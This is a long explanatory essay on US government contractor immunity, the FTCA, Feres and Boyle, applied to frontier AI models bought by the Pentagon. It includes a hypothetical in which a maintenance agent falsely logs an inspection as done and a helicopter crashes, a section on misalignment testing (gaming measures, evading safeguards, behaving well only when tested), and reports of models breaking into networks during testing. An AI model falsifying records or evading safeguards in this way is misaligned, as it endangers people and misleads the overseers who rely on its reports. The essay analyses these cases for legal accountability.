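# Government contractor immunity and the accountability of frontier AI suppliers

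## Who can be sued when a government's AI system causes harm

Government contractor immunity is a loose name for several rules of US law that protect private companies from lawsuits over work they did for the government. Courts developed these rules in cases about river works, military helicopters and bases overseas. They now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments, above all the US military, buy general-purpose AI models from a few private developers and use them where mistakes can hurt people. Someone hurt in this way could try to sue the government that used the model or the companies that supplied it. How much the companies' protection matters depends largely on how far the law lets people sue the government instead.

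### What the Pentagon has bought

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, made deals for such models with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The office capped each award at $200 million and gave the purpose as "agentic AI workflows", meaning software in which a model carries out a chain of steps rather than answering one question at a time (CDAO 2025). Within that cap, the Pentagon would pay for services as it ordered them, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

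The contract documents behind The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describe prototypes for uses ranging from combat and intelligence to logistics. They also show a closer relationship than an ordinary software sale, because a February 2026 amendment provided for OpenAI to place its own engineers with the military, including in combatant commands, to help staff install and use its system.

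GenAI.mil, a portal for everyday unclassified work, followed in December 2025. The department meant it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials described OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, as tailored to military needs. Use has grown quickly. The portal had more than 2 million users in one week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) and has attracted about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

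The third group of deals covers classified networks. On May 1, 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would deploy AI on them: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX by then included xAI, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Some accounts list only seven companies because Oracle joined later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic is not on the list because it was in a dispute with the department, now before the courts, over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

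### Developer, host and integrator

"Supplier" covers any company that provides the government with a model, and there is often more than one. The developer trains the model. A cloud host runs it on servers that meet the military's security rules. An integrator builds it into a working system, connects it to military data and decides what the user sees. One company may do several of these jobs; Google both trains Gemini and sells cloud services. Hosting alone is a large business. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) cites a 2022 cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, shared by Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

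The Maven Smart System is an example of this chain. It combines the military's data sources and helps commanders find and choose targets. Palantir, a data analytics company, is the integrator, and until 2026 the system relied on Anthropic's Claude. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that Palantir's work had moved to other developers' models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An integrator can therefore replace a system's model while the system keeps its name and users.

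This makes it harder to trace a fault. After an accident, the military may have the log of what the system did, the integrator may have the instructions it gave the model, and the developer may have the training records and test results that would help explain the model's behavior. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the company does not share its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Without the weights, a government customer cannot examine the model on its own machines, and an injured civilian knows even less.

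### Misalignment

Misalignment is a failure in which an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. If a model is told to improve a unit's repair figures and does so by editing the figures, that is misalignment, even though it literally followed its instruction. A model that misreads a part number and orders the wrong bolt has made an ordinary error.

Tests for misalignment usually give a model a goal and a chance to reach it improperly. Testers then check whether the model cheats on the measure of success, gets around a safeguard, takes steps nobody asked for, or lies about what it did. They may also vary the signs that a test is under way, since a model that behaves well only when it detects a test has not really passed. A good result is evidence about the situations testers thought to try, but it cannot rule out misconduct in others, which will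 matter when courts ask what a developer knew or should have found out.

In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a bill that would require companies with large Pentagon AI deals to report past cases of their systems evading safeguards or taking autonomous actions unprompted. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed real examples in which semi-autonomous models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

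### The helicopter case

In a hypothetical case, a military helicopter unit uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. An integrator built the agent on a developer's frontier model, and a cloud host runs it. The unit has told the agent to keep as many aircraft available as it can. When one helicopter is due for an inspection that would ground it, the agent falsely records that the inspection has taken place. On a training flight in the United States, a worn part fails and the helicopter crashes, killing a crew member on active duty and a resident on the ground.

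In a variant, the same thing happens in a war abroad and the crash kills a local civilian. The model may be either the standard commercial version, which any business could buy, or a version the developer altered at the military's request. This difference matters little in suits against the government but a good deal in suits against the developer.

The case is plausible. Toh and Ayoub list forecasting maintenance and repair needs among the military's uses of AI, and an agent that also updates the maintenance schedule would be a small extension of that use.

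### Negligence and defective products

The families' claims would begin with tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes tort law's two main functions as compensating injured people and deterring others from causing injury.

Most tort suits allege negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the injury. An employer is ordinarily liable for its employees' negligence at work. In the helicopter case, a claim might allege that a mechanic never looked at the aircraft, that an officer let the agent write to the inspection log unchecked, or that a developer released the model without sensible testing.

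Product liability is the branch of tort law for people hurt by defective products, and it recognizes three sorts of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked casting. For an AI model the nearest equivalent might be a corrupted copy on one server.
- A design defect is present in every unit. In many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, for instance a model trained differently or an agent with no power to mark inspections complete.
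- Failure to warn means that the seller left out a warning or instruction that would have made the product reasonably safe. A developer whose own tests had caught the model faking finished work, and which told no one, would face this claim.

Most states impose strict liability for manufacturing defects, so the claimant need not prove carelessness. Misalignment fits poorly in this category, however, because the faulty model is usually the one the developer meant to ship. A claim of defective design or inadequate warning is more likely to fit. All of these claims require the software to count as a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and US courts have not agreed on when software qualifies. If it does not, the claimant falls back on negligence.

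### The government's consent to suit

The resident's family could file a negligence claim against a private airline, but a claim against the United States first has to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue a government without its consent. For most of the country's history, people injured by federal employees had to ask Congress to pass a private bill paying them. Congress considered more than 1,700 such bills in 1939 and 1940 and enacted over 300. Critics thought the system burdensome and open to favoritism.

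The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946 replaced most of this with a general consent to suit. A claimant may seek money from the United States for injury, death or property loss if a federal employee caused it by a negligent or wrongful act within the scope of the job, and if a private person would be liable under the law of the place where the act occurred. The statute opens the government to claims that already exist under state law and creates no new ones. Claimants must give the agency a chance to settle before they sue, and a judge decides the case without a jury. The government paid about $525 million in FTCA claims in fiscal year 2022, by Contino and Kuersten's count.

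Apart from the exceptions, two limits on this consent matter for AI. First, it covers only the acts of government employees, and the statute excludes independent contractors from that category. If the negligence was the supplier's, the government is not liable for it, and the injured person has to sue the supplier. Second, the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the FTCA does not permit strict liability claims over ultrahazardous activities. The family therefore cannot win merely by showing that the government ran a dangerous machine.

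Claimants under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) have to identify a federal employee who was careless. The Act's definition of "employee" includes service members and people acting officially for an agency, and it is hard to see how software could qualify. Claimants cannot sue the employee personally instead, because federal employees are immune from tort suits over acts within the scope of their jobs, even when an exception to the FTCA prevents any recovery from the government.

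### Decisions that courts will not second-guess

The U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* excludes thirteen categories of claim from the government's consent to be sued. The most important is the discretionary function exception, which preserves immunity for choices that the law leaves to officials, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". It is meant to stop judges from reviewing policy decisions through injury suits.

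Courts apply the discretionary function exception in two steps. They ask whether the employee's conduct involved judgment or choice, and then whether the choice was of a kind that involves public policy considerations. If both are true, the suit fails. Two cases in Contino and Kuersten illustrate the test. In *Rich v. United States* (2015), a gang stabbed a federal prisoner, who argued that officials should have housed him elsewhere. The rules allowed officials to separate inmates but did not require it, so the decision was discretionary. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the government had allegedly licensed a polio vaccine maker without first receiving test data that the law required. Officials had no choice about that requirement, so the suit could go ahead.

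The resident's family would need to show that the crash resembles the vaccine case more than the prison case. Choosing to use AI for maintenance, picking the supplier and deciding how much testing to pay for all look like protected policy choices, even if they turned out badly. But if a binding regulation requires a qualified person to examine the part before the helicopter flies, the mechanic or officer who let it fly without that examination had no discretion to exercise. If the regulation instead lets the commander decide how far to rely on the agent's entries, the government has a much better defense. The family's prospects may therefore depend on how strictly the military wrote its maintenance rules when it introduced the agent.

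The government could also argue that the claim arises out of misrepresentation, which is excluded too, because a false inspection record is central to the case. That argument seems weak, since the resident never relied on the record and the family's complaint is that nobody did the inspection. On balance, the family can sue the government, but they might not win.

### Injuries in war and abroad

The local civilian's family in the overseas variant is much worse off. The FTCA excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country", and the Supreme Court applies that exclusion whenever the injury occurs abroad, even if the negligent act occurred in the United States. In *S.H. v. United States* (2017), a family alleged that Air Force officials in California had negligently approved its move to a base in Spain, where the mother gave birth prematurely and her daughter was injured. The claim failed because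 the injury occurred in Spain. By the same reasoning, proving that the agent ran on a server in Virginia, or that an official in Washington had approved it, would not help the civilian's family.

A separate exception covers claims arising out of the military's combatant activities in time of war. Whether it applies to this crash would depend on what the helicopter was doing, but the family loses either way. Their only remaining option is to apply for payment. Federal law allows the armed forces to settle some claims by inhabitants of foreign countries, though the Army's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also exclude claims arising from combatant activities. The military decides whether to pay, without a trial to determine who was at fault.

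### Service members

The obstacle for the crew member is a rule that is not in the text of the FTCA. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court dismissed three claims, one over a death in a barracks fire and two over military surgery. It held that the government is not liable under the FTCA for injuries to service members that arise out of activity "incident to service". Courts justify the rule by citing military discipline and the disability and death benefits that service members and their families already receive.

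The rule can bar suits even when the service member was off duty. In *Beck v. United States*, an Air Force sergeant was riding home for lunch when a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, turned her van into his path and killed him. The lower courts applied *Feres* and dismissed his widow's suit, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that *Feres* has no basis in the statute and that a trip home for lunch is not military service. Justice Sotomayor agreed that *Feres* is hard to justify but thought changing it was up to Congress.

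Congress has so far made only narrow changes. In 2019 it created an administrative route for some military malpractice claims, and a 2022 law lets people sue over contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base. A June 2026 bill, described in Kime (2026), *Bipartisan bill would let service members sue US military for sexual assault*, would add another exception. None of these would cover a crew member's death in a training-flight crash. That is a far clearer case than the sergeant on his motorcycle, and the family cannot sue the government.

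### The remaining defendant

With that route closed, the crew member's family and the foreign civilian's family have strong reason to sue the developer, the host and the integrator. The resident's family has reason to add them as defendants too, in case its claim against the government fails under the discretionary function exception. Companies do not share federal employees' personal immunity, and they have the money to pay damages. Product liability also offers theories of fault that do not require plaintiffs to identify a particular person who was careless.

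*Feres* adds to the pressure on suppliers. In *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a supplier facing a service member's claim cannot obtain reimbursement from the government under the FTCA, for essentially the same reasons that the service member cannot sue. If the crew member's family wins against the integrator, the integrator cannot use that statute to recover a share of the damages from the government, even if the unit's officers ignored every warning it gave them. Suppliers therefore have a strong interest in defenses of their own. The Supreme Court gave them one in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that the Court drew on the government's discretionary function exception.

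## The government contractor defense for equipment built to specification

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) arose from the crash of a Marine CH-53D helicopter into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training flight on April 27, 1983. The copilot, Lieutenant David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut once the aircraft was submerged. Other equipment also blocked the way to the handle.

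Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies, under Virginia law, claiming that it had designed the escape system badly and botched a repair to the flight controls. A jury awarded $725,000 without saying which claim it accepted. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, rejected both claims. It saw no proof that Sikorsky rather than the Navy had done the faulty repair, and it held that a "military contractor defense" protected the hatch design. No statute created such a defense, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that judges could recognize one.

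### Why federal law displaced Virginia's

Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion rests on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Courts usually find preemption only where a federal statute clearly displaces state law or directly conflicts with it, but Scalia relied on an exception for a few areas of "uniquely federal interests," in which federal judges may make the rule themselves. Two of these areas, the government's rights and duties under its contracts and the liability of federal officials for their official acts, were close to Boyle's case. A suit between a dead man's father and a manufacturer fits neither exactly, but Scalia thought it still affected the government, because a supplier that faces liability for a design the government ordered will either refuse to build it or charge more.

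A federal interest displaces state law only if there is also a "significant conflict" between the two. In one of Scalia's examples, the government orders an air conditioner by cooling capacity and leaves its construction to the manufacturer. If state law requires some safety feature, the manufacturer can add it and still deliver the promised cooling, so state law would generally apply. Sikorsky's contract, by contrast, called for the hatch shown in the specifications, while Virginia law, as Boyle's father understood it, required another kind.

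Even a direct conflict between a contractor's state-law duty and its federal contract does not always displace state law. If a procurement officer orders stock helicopters by model number and their escape hatches happen to open outward, the government has no significant interest in that feature. A private customer who bought the same model could sue over its design, and Scalia saw little reason to treat the government's purchase differently.

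The Fourth Circuit had used the *Feres* rule on service members' injuries to decide which designs were protected. Scalia rejected this approach because *Feres* went too far, barring a Marine's suit even over a stock helicopter, yet would not stop a civilian from suing over the noise of a fighter's engines. He relied instead on the discretionary function exception. He wrote that it protects decisions like the choice of a design for military equipment, which often means trading safety against combat effectiveness. If a jury may not second-guess that choice in a suit against the government, it should not do so in a suit against the company that built what the government chose.

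### The three conditions

Under *Boyle*, a state cannot impose liability for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment met those specifications; and
3. the supplier told the government about any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The requirements of approval and conformity make it likely that a government officer, and not only the supplier, considered the feature in dispute. Without the duty to warn, the defense would give suppliers a reason to conceal dangers, since reporting one might lose them the contract and keeping quiet would expose them to no liability. The jury decides whether the facts meet the conditions, unless the evidence could support only one answer. The Supreme Court sent Boyle's case back because it could not tell whether the Fourth Circuit had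 followed that rule.

Boyle's father had asked for the stricter rule that the Eleventh Circuit was then using. It required a supplier to show either that it had played almost no part in the design, or that it had warned of the risks, described the safer alternatives it reasonably knew of, and received clear permission to go ahead. Scalia allowed that this might be a reasonable rule of tort law, but he thought it would discourage suppliers from helping with design work. A supplier can therefore write the specifications itself and keep the defense if the government really approves them. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court stressed that the protection is narrow and covers only what the government directed a contractor to do.

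### Who would pay for the judgments

The majority's legal argument rested partly on an economic one. Scalia wrote, without giving figures, that defense suppliers would "predictably raise their prices" to cover liability or insure against it, so the Treasury would end up paying for choices that the Federal Tort Claims Act shields. The prediction is plausible for future contracts, but a company cannot easily reprice helicopters it delivered years ago.

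Justice William Brennan, joined by Justices Thurgood Marshall and Harry Blackmun, argued that this reasoning failed even if suppliers do pass on the cost. The Court had held in other settings that the government's immunity did not extend to private companies just because they passed costs on to the government through their prices. Brennan also saw a tension in the majority's reasoning, because if suppliers recover nearly everything from the government, the threat of a lawsuit should barely affect how they behave, and they hardly need protection from it.

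His most interesting objection was that liability could save the government money overall, even if it raised equipment prices. Tort law is supposed to make companies prevent injuries when prevention costs less than the injuries would. The government bears much of the loss when bad equipment kills or injures service members, so it would benefit if liability led to safer equipment. The majority had no evidence that these savings would not exceed the price increases.

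Brennan also thought the defense far too broad. It would protect a supplier whose mistake any competent engineer would have caught, as long as a procurement officer had signed off, even if the officer never noticed the flaw. It would apply to civilians' claims as well as service members', and as far as he could tell to any made-to-order product, including a federal building with a faulty elevator. Congress had considered bills to limit contractors' liability and had passed none. Brennan noted that if the helicopter had crashed three miles farther out, the family could have sued under a federal statute on deaths at sea, which has no explicit contractor defense. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented separately, arguing that Congress was better equipped than judges to balance military efficiency against individual rights.

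Critics still complain that *Boyle* was judicial lawmaking, partly because Scalia wrote the opinion. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) notes that he generally disfavored judge-made federal law, and that numerous critics have called the decision inconsistent with his principles. But *Boyle* remains the law, and most later disputes have been over what its conditions require.

### Real review and rubber stamps

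Brennan's worry about signatures came up within a year in the Fifth Circuit's *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp* (1989). In 1982 five Navy divers died aboard the USS *Grayback*, a missile submarine that the Navy had converted to carry divers. As they drained a flooded diving chamber, a partly closed ventilation valve let a vacuum form. Neither the divers nor the crew could see that the valve was not fully open.

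The Navy had set out the basic concept in a 339-page document, with two pages and a diagram on the diving chamber. General Dynamics turned that into 71 pages of working drawings. A government employee signed every drawing in a box marked "approved", but the Navy never carried out a formal safety review of the system. The Navy's concept had called for a diver to control the draining from inside a lighted, air-filled bubble, but General Dynamics put the valve's hand wheel out of reach of anyone in the bubble. The Fifth Circuit upheld the judgment for the families. The court reasoned that if officials accept a supplier's decisions "without any substantive review or evaluation", the supplier is the one exercising discretion, and there is no government choice to protect.

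In *Kerstetter v. Pacific Scientific Company* (2000), the Fifth Circuit found that the government had substantively reviewed the design. A Navy instructor died in 1995 after his harness opened during a maneuver and he went through the canopy of a T-34C training plane. The Navy had begun testing the plane in 1973, criticized its early restraints, tested a new design and approved the drawings. The instructor's mother argued that the manufacturer had bought the restraint off the shelf. The court held that this did not matter because Navy engineers had approved these particular parts for use in a complex aircraft, which it distinguished from ordering light bulbs. A standard component can therefore qualify for the defense if the government examines its use closely enough.

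The government's review must cover the feature that caused the harm, although officials need not have noticed the defect. In *Snell v. Bell Helicopter Textron Inc*, a 1997 case about a drive shaft coupling, specialists had reviewed the helicopter's specification line by line, but the Ninth Circuit still required evidence that a government officer had considered the particular design feature. A supplier also cannot rely on a government request for something simple or failsafe, because courts do not treat such general aims as reasonably precise specifications.

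### Bad designs and bad copies

The defense covers defects in design but not a supplier's failure to build an approved design properly, so the outcome can depend on how a court classifies the defect. The leading example is the Eleventh Circuit's *Harduvel v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1989). Captain Theodore Harduvel died in 1982 when his F-16 fighter hit a mountain in South Korea. His widow argued that wires in the aircraft had rubbed against each other or nearby parts, causing an electrical failure that disabled his instruments while he was flying through cloud. General Dynamics blamed a reaction to medication and pilot error. The jury found defects of both design and manufacture and awarded $3.1 million.

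The Eleventh Circuit reversed. It held that an aircraft that matches its plans but behaves in unwanted ways has a design defect. The widow's evidence was about F-16s in general, which had more than eleven miles of wire packed tightly into a vibrating airframe, and there was no evidence that workers had assembled Harduvel's plane wrongly. A general military specification against wire chafing did not help her either, because the court read it as a warning about an unwanted condition and held that failing to avoid that condition did not turn a design defect into a manufacturing defect.

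Once the court treated the case as one about design, General Dynamics met every condition. Air Force engineers had examined the electrical system for years and asked for changes. The Air Force had also known about chafing since 1979 or 1980, partly from its own field reports, and had chosen to manage it with inspections every 100 flying hours while continuing to buy the plane.

How a defect is classified does not always favor the supplier. In *Bailey v. McDonnell Douglas* (1993), the Fifth Circuit revived a manufacturing defect claim over a military aircraft that a lower court had dismissed under the contractor defense.

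### Warnings to users and to the government

*Tate v. Boeing Helicopters* (6th Cir. 1995) arose from the crash of an Army Chinook that was carrying a concrete block of nearly eight tons on a night training flight in Kentucky. The block lodged in a hillside, one of the slings would not come off its hook, and the helicopter pitched into the ground. The victims' families could not sue over the hook's design, because the Army had studied which way it faced and how far it swung. The lower court had also dismissed their claim that Boeing should have warned the crew, but the Sixth Circuit sent that claim back.

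The court reasoned that approving a hook does not mean approving the instructions that come with it. To defend against a claim about warnings, the supplier must show that the government exercised its discretion over the warnings, that the supplier gave the warnings the government approved, and that it told the government of dangers only the supplier knew about. Some other appeals courts have seemed to demand more, such as proof that the government dictated the wording or prohibited a health warning. In the Sixth Circuit, real approval of the supplier's own draft is enough.

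According to the Fifth Circuit, a supplier's duty to inform the government covers only the dangers it actually knew about, not those it should have discovered. The defense can therefore still apply when neither side noticed a defect.

### Goods for civilian use

The three conditions refer to "military equipment", but *Boyle*'s reasoning about federal purchases would apply almost as well to a mail truck as to a helicopter. Courts disagree about whether the defense covers nonmilitary products. By 2008, trial and appellate courts had extended it to such products, according to Reed Smith's *Government Contracts Litigation Reporter* (2008). The Third Circuit, for instance, applied it in 1993 to an ambulance built to federal specifications. The Ninth Circuit had confined the defense to military equipment in 1990, in a case about paint for civilian work by the Army Corps of Engineers.

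Even under the broader approach, suppliers must still meet the defense's conditions. After Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans residents sued a contractor that had cleared land beside a canal for the Army Corps of Engineers. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit described a long exchange of comments in which the Corps reviewed the contractor's work plans, but it refused the contractor immunity because the Corps had not approved reasonably precise specifications for filling the holes the work left.

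### Agent Orange

The makers of Agent Orange won under the defense even though nobody had ordered its most dangerous ingredient, dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of the manufacturing process. Dow, Monsanto and other companies made the herbicide to a formula specified by the military, which sprayed it in Vietnam to strip away the forest cover. Veterans who blamed the traces of dioxin for their illnesses sued, and in 1984, four years before *Boyle*, the companies settled with a large class of them for $180 million. Other veterans, whose illnesses appeared later, brought new suits. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for the companies.

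The veterans argued that the government had never approved the dioxin. The court held that the military had effectively approved the herbicide as delivered by continuing to order it after learning it was toxic. The companies also had not withheld a danger unknown to the military, which knew at least as much about the risks as they did. Continued use had also counted in the F-16 case, where officials likewise knew about the hazard and decided to accept it.

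### The 3M earplugs

3M also sold its product to the military for years, but it had a much weaker case. The Combat Arms earplug had a green end that blocked steady noise and a yellow end with a filter that softened gunfire while letting the wearer hear speech. Aearo Technologies, which 3M acquired in 2007, had developed it using a filter invented by a French-German research institute. Service members later sued over hearing damage, and 3M argued that the earplug followed the military's specifications. In July 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected the defense for every claim (*In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation*, 2020).

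The court's account of the development explains why. At a 1997 meeting, Doug Ohlin, who managed the Army's hearing program, said the Army would be interested only in a two-ended plug. Aearo then drew up its own design and sent Ohlin 25 samples, apparently without being asked. In 1999 Ohlin objected that they were too long for the Army's carrying case and stuck out too far to wear with a helmet. Aearo shortened them, again to its own design, and Ohlin found the new samples acceptable. The Army never received the design drawings or issued a specification. It placed its first order in July 1999 and did not sign a procurement contract with Aearo until 2006.

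The Army's one firm request was closely related to the alleged defect, since users claimed that the plug was too short for many ears. But Ohlin had told Aearo only what the earplug had to fit. He left the company to work out how to make it fit and whether the result would still protect hearing. In a passage quoted by Seeger Weiss, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, Judge Casey Rodgers found no evidence that the Army had designed the earplug or approved specifications for it. A commentary published by Mondaq reduced the ruling to the rule that a manufacturer without a government design contract gets no immunity.

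Aearo's own tests made matters worse. Four months after deliveries began, the company realized it had never measured how much noise this version blocked. Its scientists tested the plug and described the results in a July 2000 internal paper known as the Flange Report. They found the green end too short to insert properly, especially in medium and large ear canals. The flanges on the opposite end could also press back and loosen the plug, often without the wearer noticing. Folding those flanges back before insertion produced acceptable results, but Aearo had not designed the plug to be worn that way.

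The two sides disputed what Aearo told the government about its test results, but the record showed that the Army never saw the Flange Report, which came out only in 2014, during a lawsuit against 3M by a competitor, Moldex-Metric. The military's repeat orders were therefore not evidence of the kind of informed acceptance that had helped the makers of Agent Orange.

Moldex then brought a whistleblower suit under the False Claims Act, a federal law against cheating the government. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, 3M agreed in 2018 to pay $9.1 million over allegations that it knowingly sold the earplugs without disclosing their defects. The Star Tribune's *3M settles defective combat earplug case for $9.1 million* (2018) reported that 3M did not admit liability.

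The users' claims cost 3M far more. The company appealed after losing the first trial, and according to Lawsuit Information Center's *3M’s Appeal of the First Earplug Bellwether Verdict*, a win on the contractor defense could have halted the whole litigation. 3M settled before the Eleventh Circuit ruled. Fortune (2023) reported an expected settlement of more than $5 billion, and the agreement 3M announced days later came to about $6 billion, some 650 times what it had paid the government.

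## Whether a frontier AI model would qualify for the contractor defense

No court has decided whether the *Boyle* defense covers an AI model. The closest rulings are about consumer chatbots, which no government agency had ordered or approved. A developer sued over the helicopter crash would therefore have to argue from cases about hatches, wiring and earplugs. It would first have to persuade a court that the defense can cover a model, and then meet the defense's three conditions, on specification, conformity and warning.

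### Products and services

Injured people usually want a court to call software a product, while developers usually prefer to call it a service. In a military case, developers might instead argue that it is a product, because the *Boyle* defense concerns defects in equipment.

*AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains that for decades courts mostly treated software as a service and settled disputes under the user agreement. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an important departure from that approach. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims brought by a mother who blamed her son's suicide on an app that lets users talk to invented characters. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself, such as its lack of age checks, and not from the ideas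 or expressions in it.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objected that product liability law is for physical goods, and that nobody can describe an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection has some force for a chatbot, which mostly produces conversation, but less for the maintenance agent. The false words the agent wrote in a log caused harm by taking a helicopter off the list of aircraft due for inspection. A court could call that a malfunction without deciding whether conversation can be a product.

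*Garcia* is also a weak precedent. The judge ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and the case settled before any ruling on the merits. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are extending their analysis of design features from social media to AI, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question of whether the chatbot is a product as still open.

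Later cases have not settled the matter. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but the court would not extend product liability to their platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve suits that California judges have coordinated as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases," but that name does not determine whether product liability applies. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still learning whether the company can be held legally responsible.

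Developers dispute that product liability law covers their chatbots. OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida, in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Google argued in May that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable targets for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

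If a company made these arguments and later wanted a court to see its model as military equipment, the families' lawyers would quote its earlier briefs against it. The arguments would not defeat the contractor defense, however, because state law decides what counts as a product, while federal law decides how far the defense reaches, and the defense can apply to claims of negligent design as well as strict liability.

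The judge in *Garcia* also let the mother proceed against Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman worried that this reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for harm from products that other companies build on its model. A military supplier whose model is part of an integrator's maintenance agent is in much the same position as Google. Companies that host models may also face liability, since the judge relied in part on Google's tailored cloud services in allowing an aiding-and-abetting claim to go forward.

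### Access through the cloud

A developer may sell the military the use of a model without handing over the model itself. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the safeguards around it, including classifiers, programs that screen how people use it. Because the Pentagon gets access to a system that OpenAI keeps and runs, the arrangement looks more like a service contract than the purchase of a helicopter.

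The distinction has some support in the law. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that *Boyle* involved a procurement contract, while the company in *Hencely* was hired to perform work on a base. The Court also cited a 2008 notice in which the Defense Department told contractors that *Boyle* did not protect those outside procurement. Attempts to extend the defense to service contracts have had "mixed and limited success", according to the law firm Cohen Seglias. One attempt succeeded in 1993, when a federal court in Kentucky approved the defense for a company that ran a government nuclear plant and had allegedly contaminated the groundwater.

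Cloud access probably would not defeat the defense by itself. *Boyle* found no basis for separating a contract to do work from a contract to supply goods, as long as the contractor faithfully carried out what the government wanted. *Hencely* then compared a services contract to Justice Scalia's hypothetical air conditioner, and the comparison depended on whether the government had ordered the conduct that caused the injury. A court could ask the same question about a model on a distant server. However, cloud access makes the other conditions harder to meet, because a developer that runs the model also decides how it changes.

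### What the government approved

The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Hencely* that there is generally no preemption when the government buys a stock model or when its specifications don't address the defect. Both situations apply to a standard commercial AI model. Its developer finished designing it for mostly civilian customers before the military ordered it, and the purchasing documents are unlikely to mention the behaviors it acquired in training.

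The Pentagon has bought models of this kind. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when OpenAI joined GenAI.mil, it offered the same ChatGPT that the public used, with the standard guardrails, while Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. When OpenAI won its first Pentagon contract in June 2025, it described a program that would include "custom models for national security" (The Washington Times, *OpenAI scores $200 million contract*).

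Altering a model for the government helps the developer's defense only if the change relates to the defect, because appeals courts have required evidence that the government considered the particular feature in dispute. An official who asks for a model that refuses fewer requests has thought about refusals, but may never have thought about whether the model reports its own work honestly.

Contracts for new technology often leave such features open. Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025), in *Has the law of products liability kept up*, gives the example of the Army's mixed-reality headset program, worth up to $21.88 billion and first awarded to Microsoft. A 2022 audit found that the product description contained no measure of user acceptance, even though the Army judged the system only by user acceptance. Skubisz-Gonzalez doubts that anyone could have written reasonably precise specifications for the headset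 and thinks the defense might not apply to it.

The 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are similarly loose. All four contracts, which The Intercept obtained, provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" to deal with problems in areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. This is a plan for working together that leaves the design to be decided along the way. Later documents could fill the gap if officials reviewed and approved particular design choices, so a developer would want to produce meeting notes, test plans and sign-offs as well as the contract.

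The military could also specify test results, such as requiring a model to schedule 95% of repairs correctly and finish each schedule within a minute. These targets are precise, but they resemble the air conditioner's cooling capacity. The developer could meet both and also train the model not to invent inspections, so state law could require that training without conflicting with the contract. A limit on false entries would be different because it would address the defect directly.

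### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

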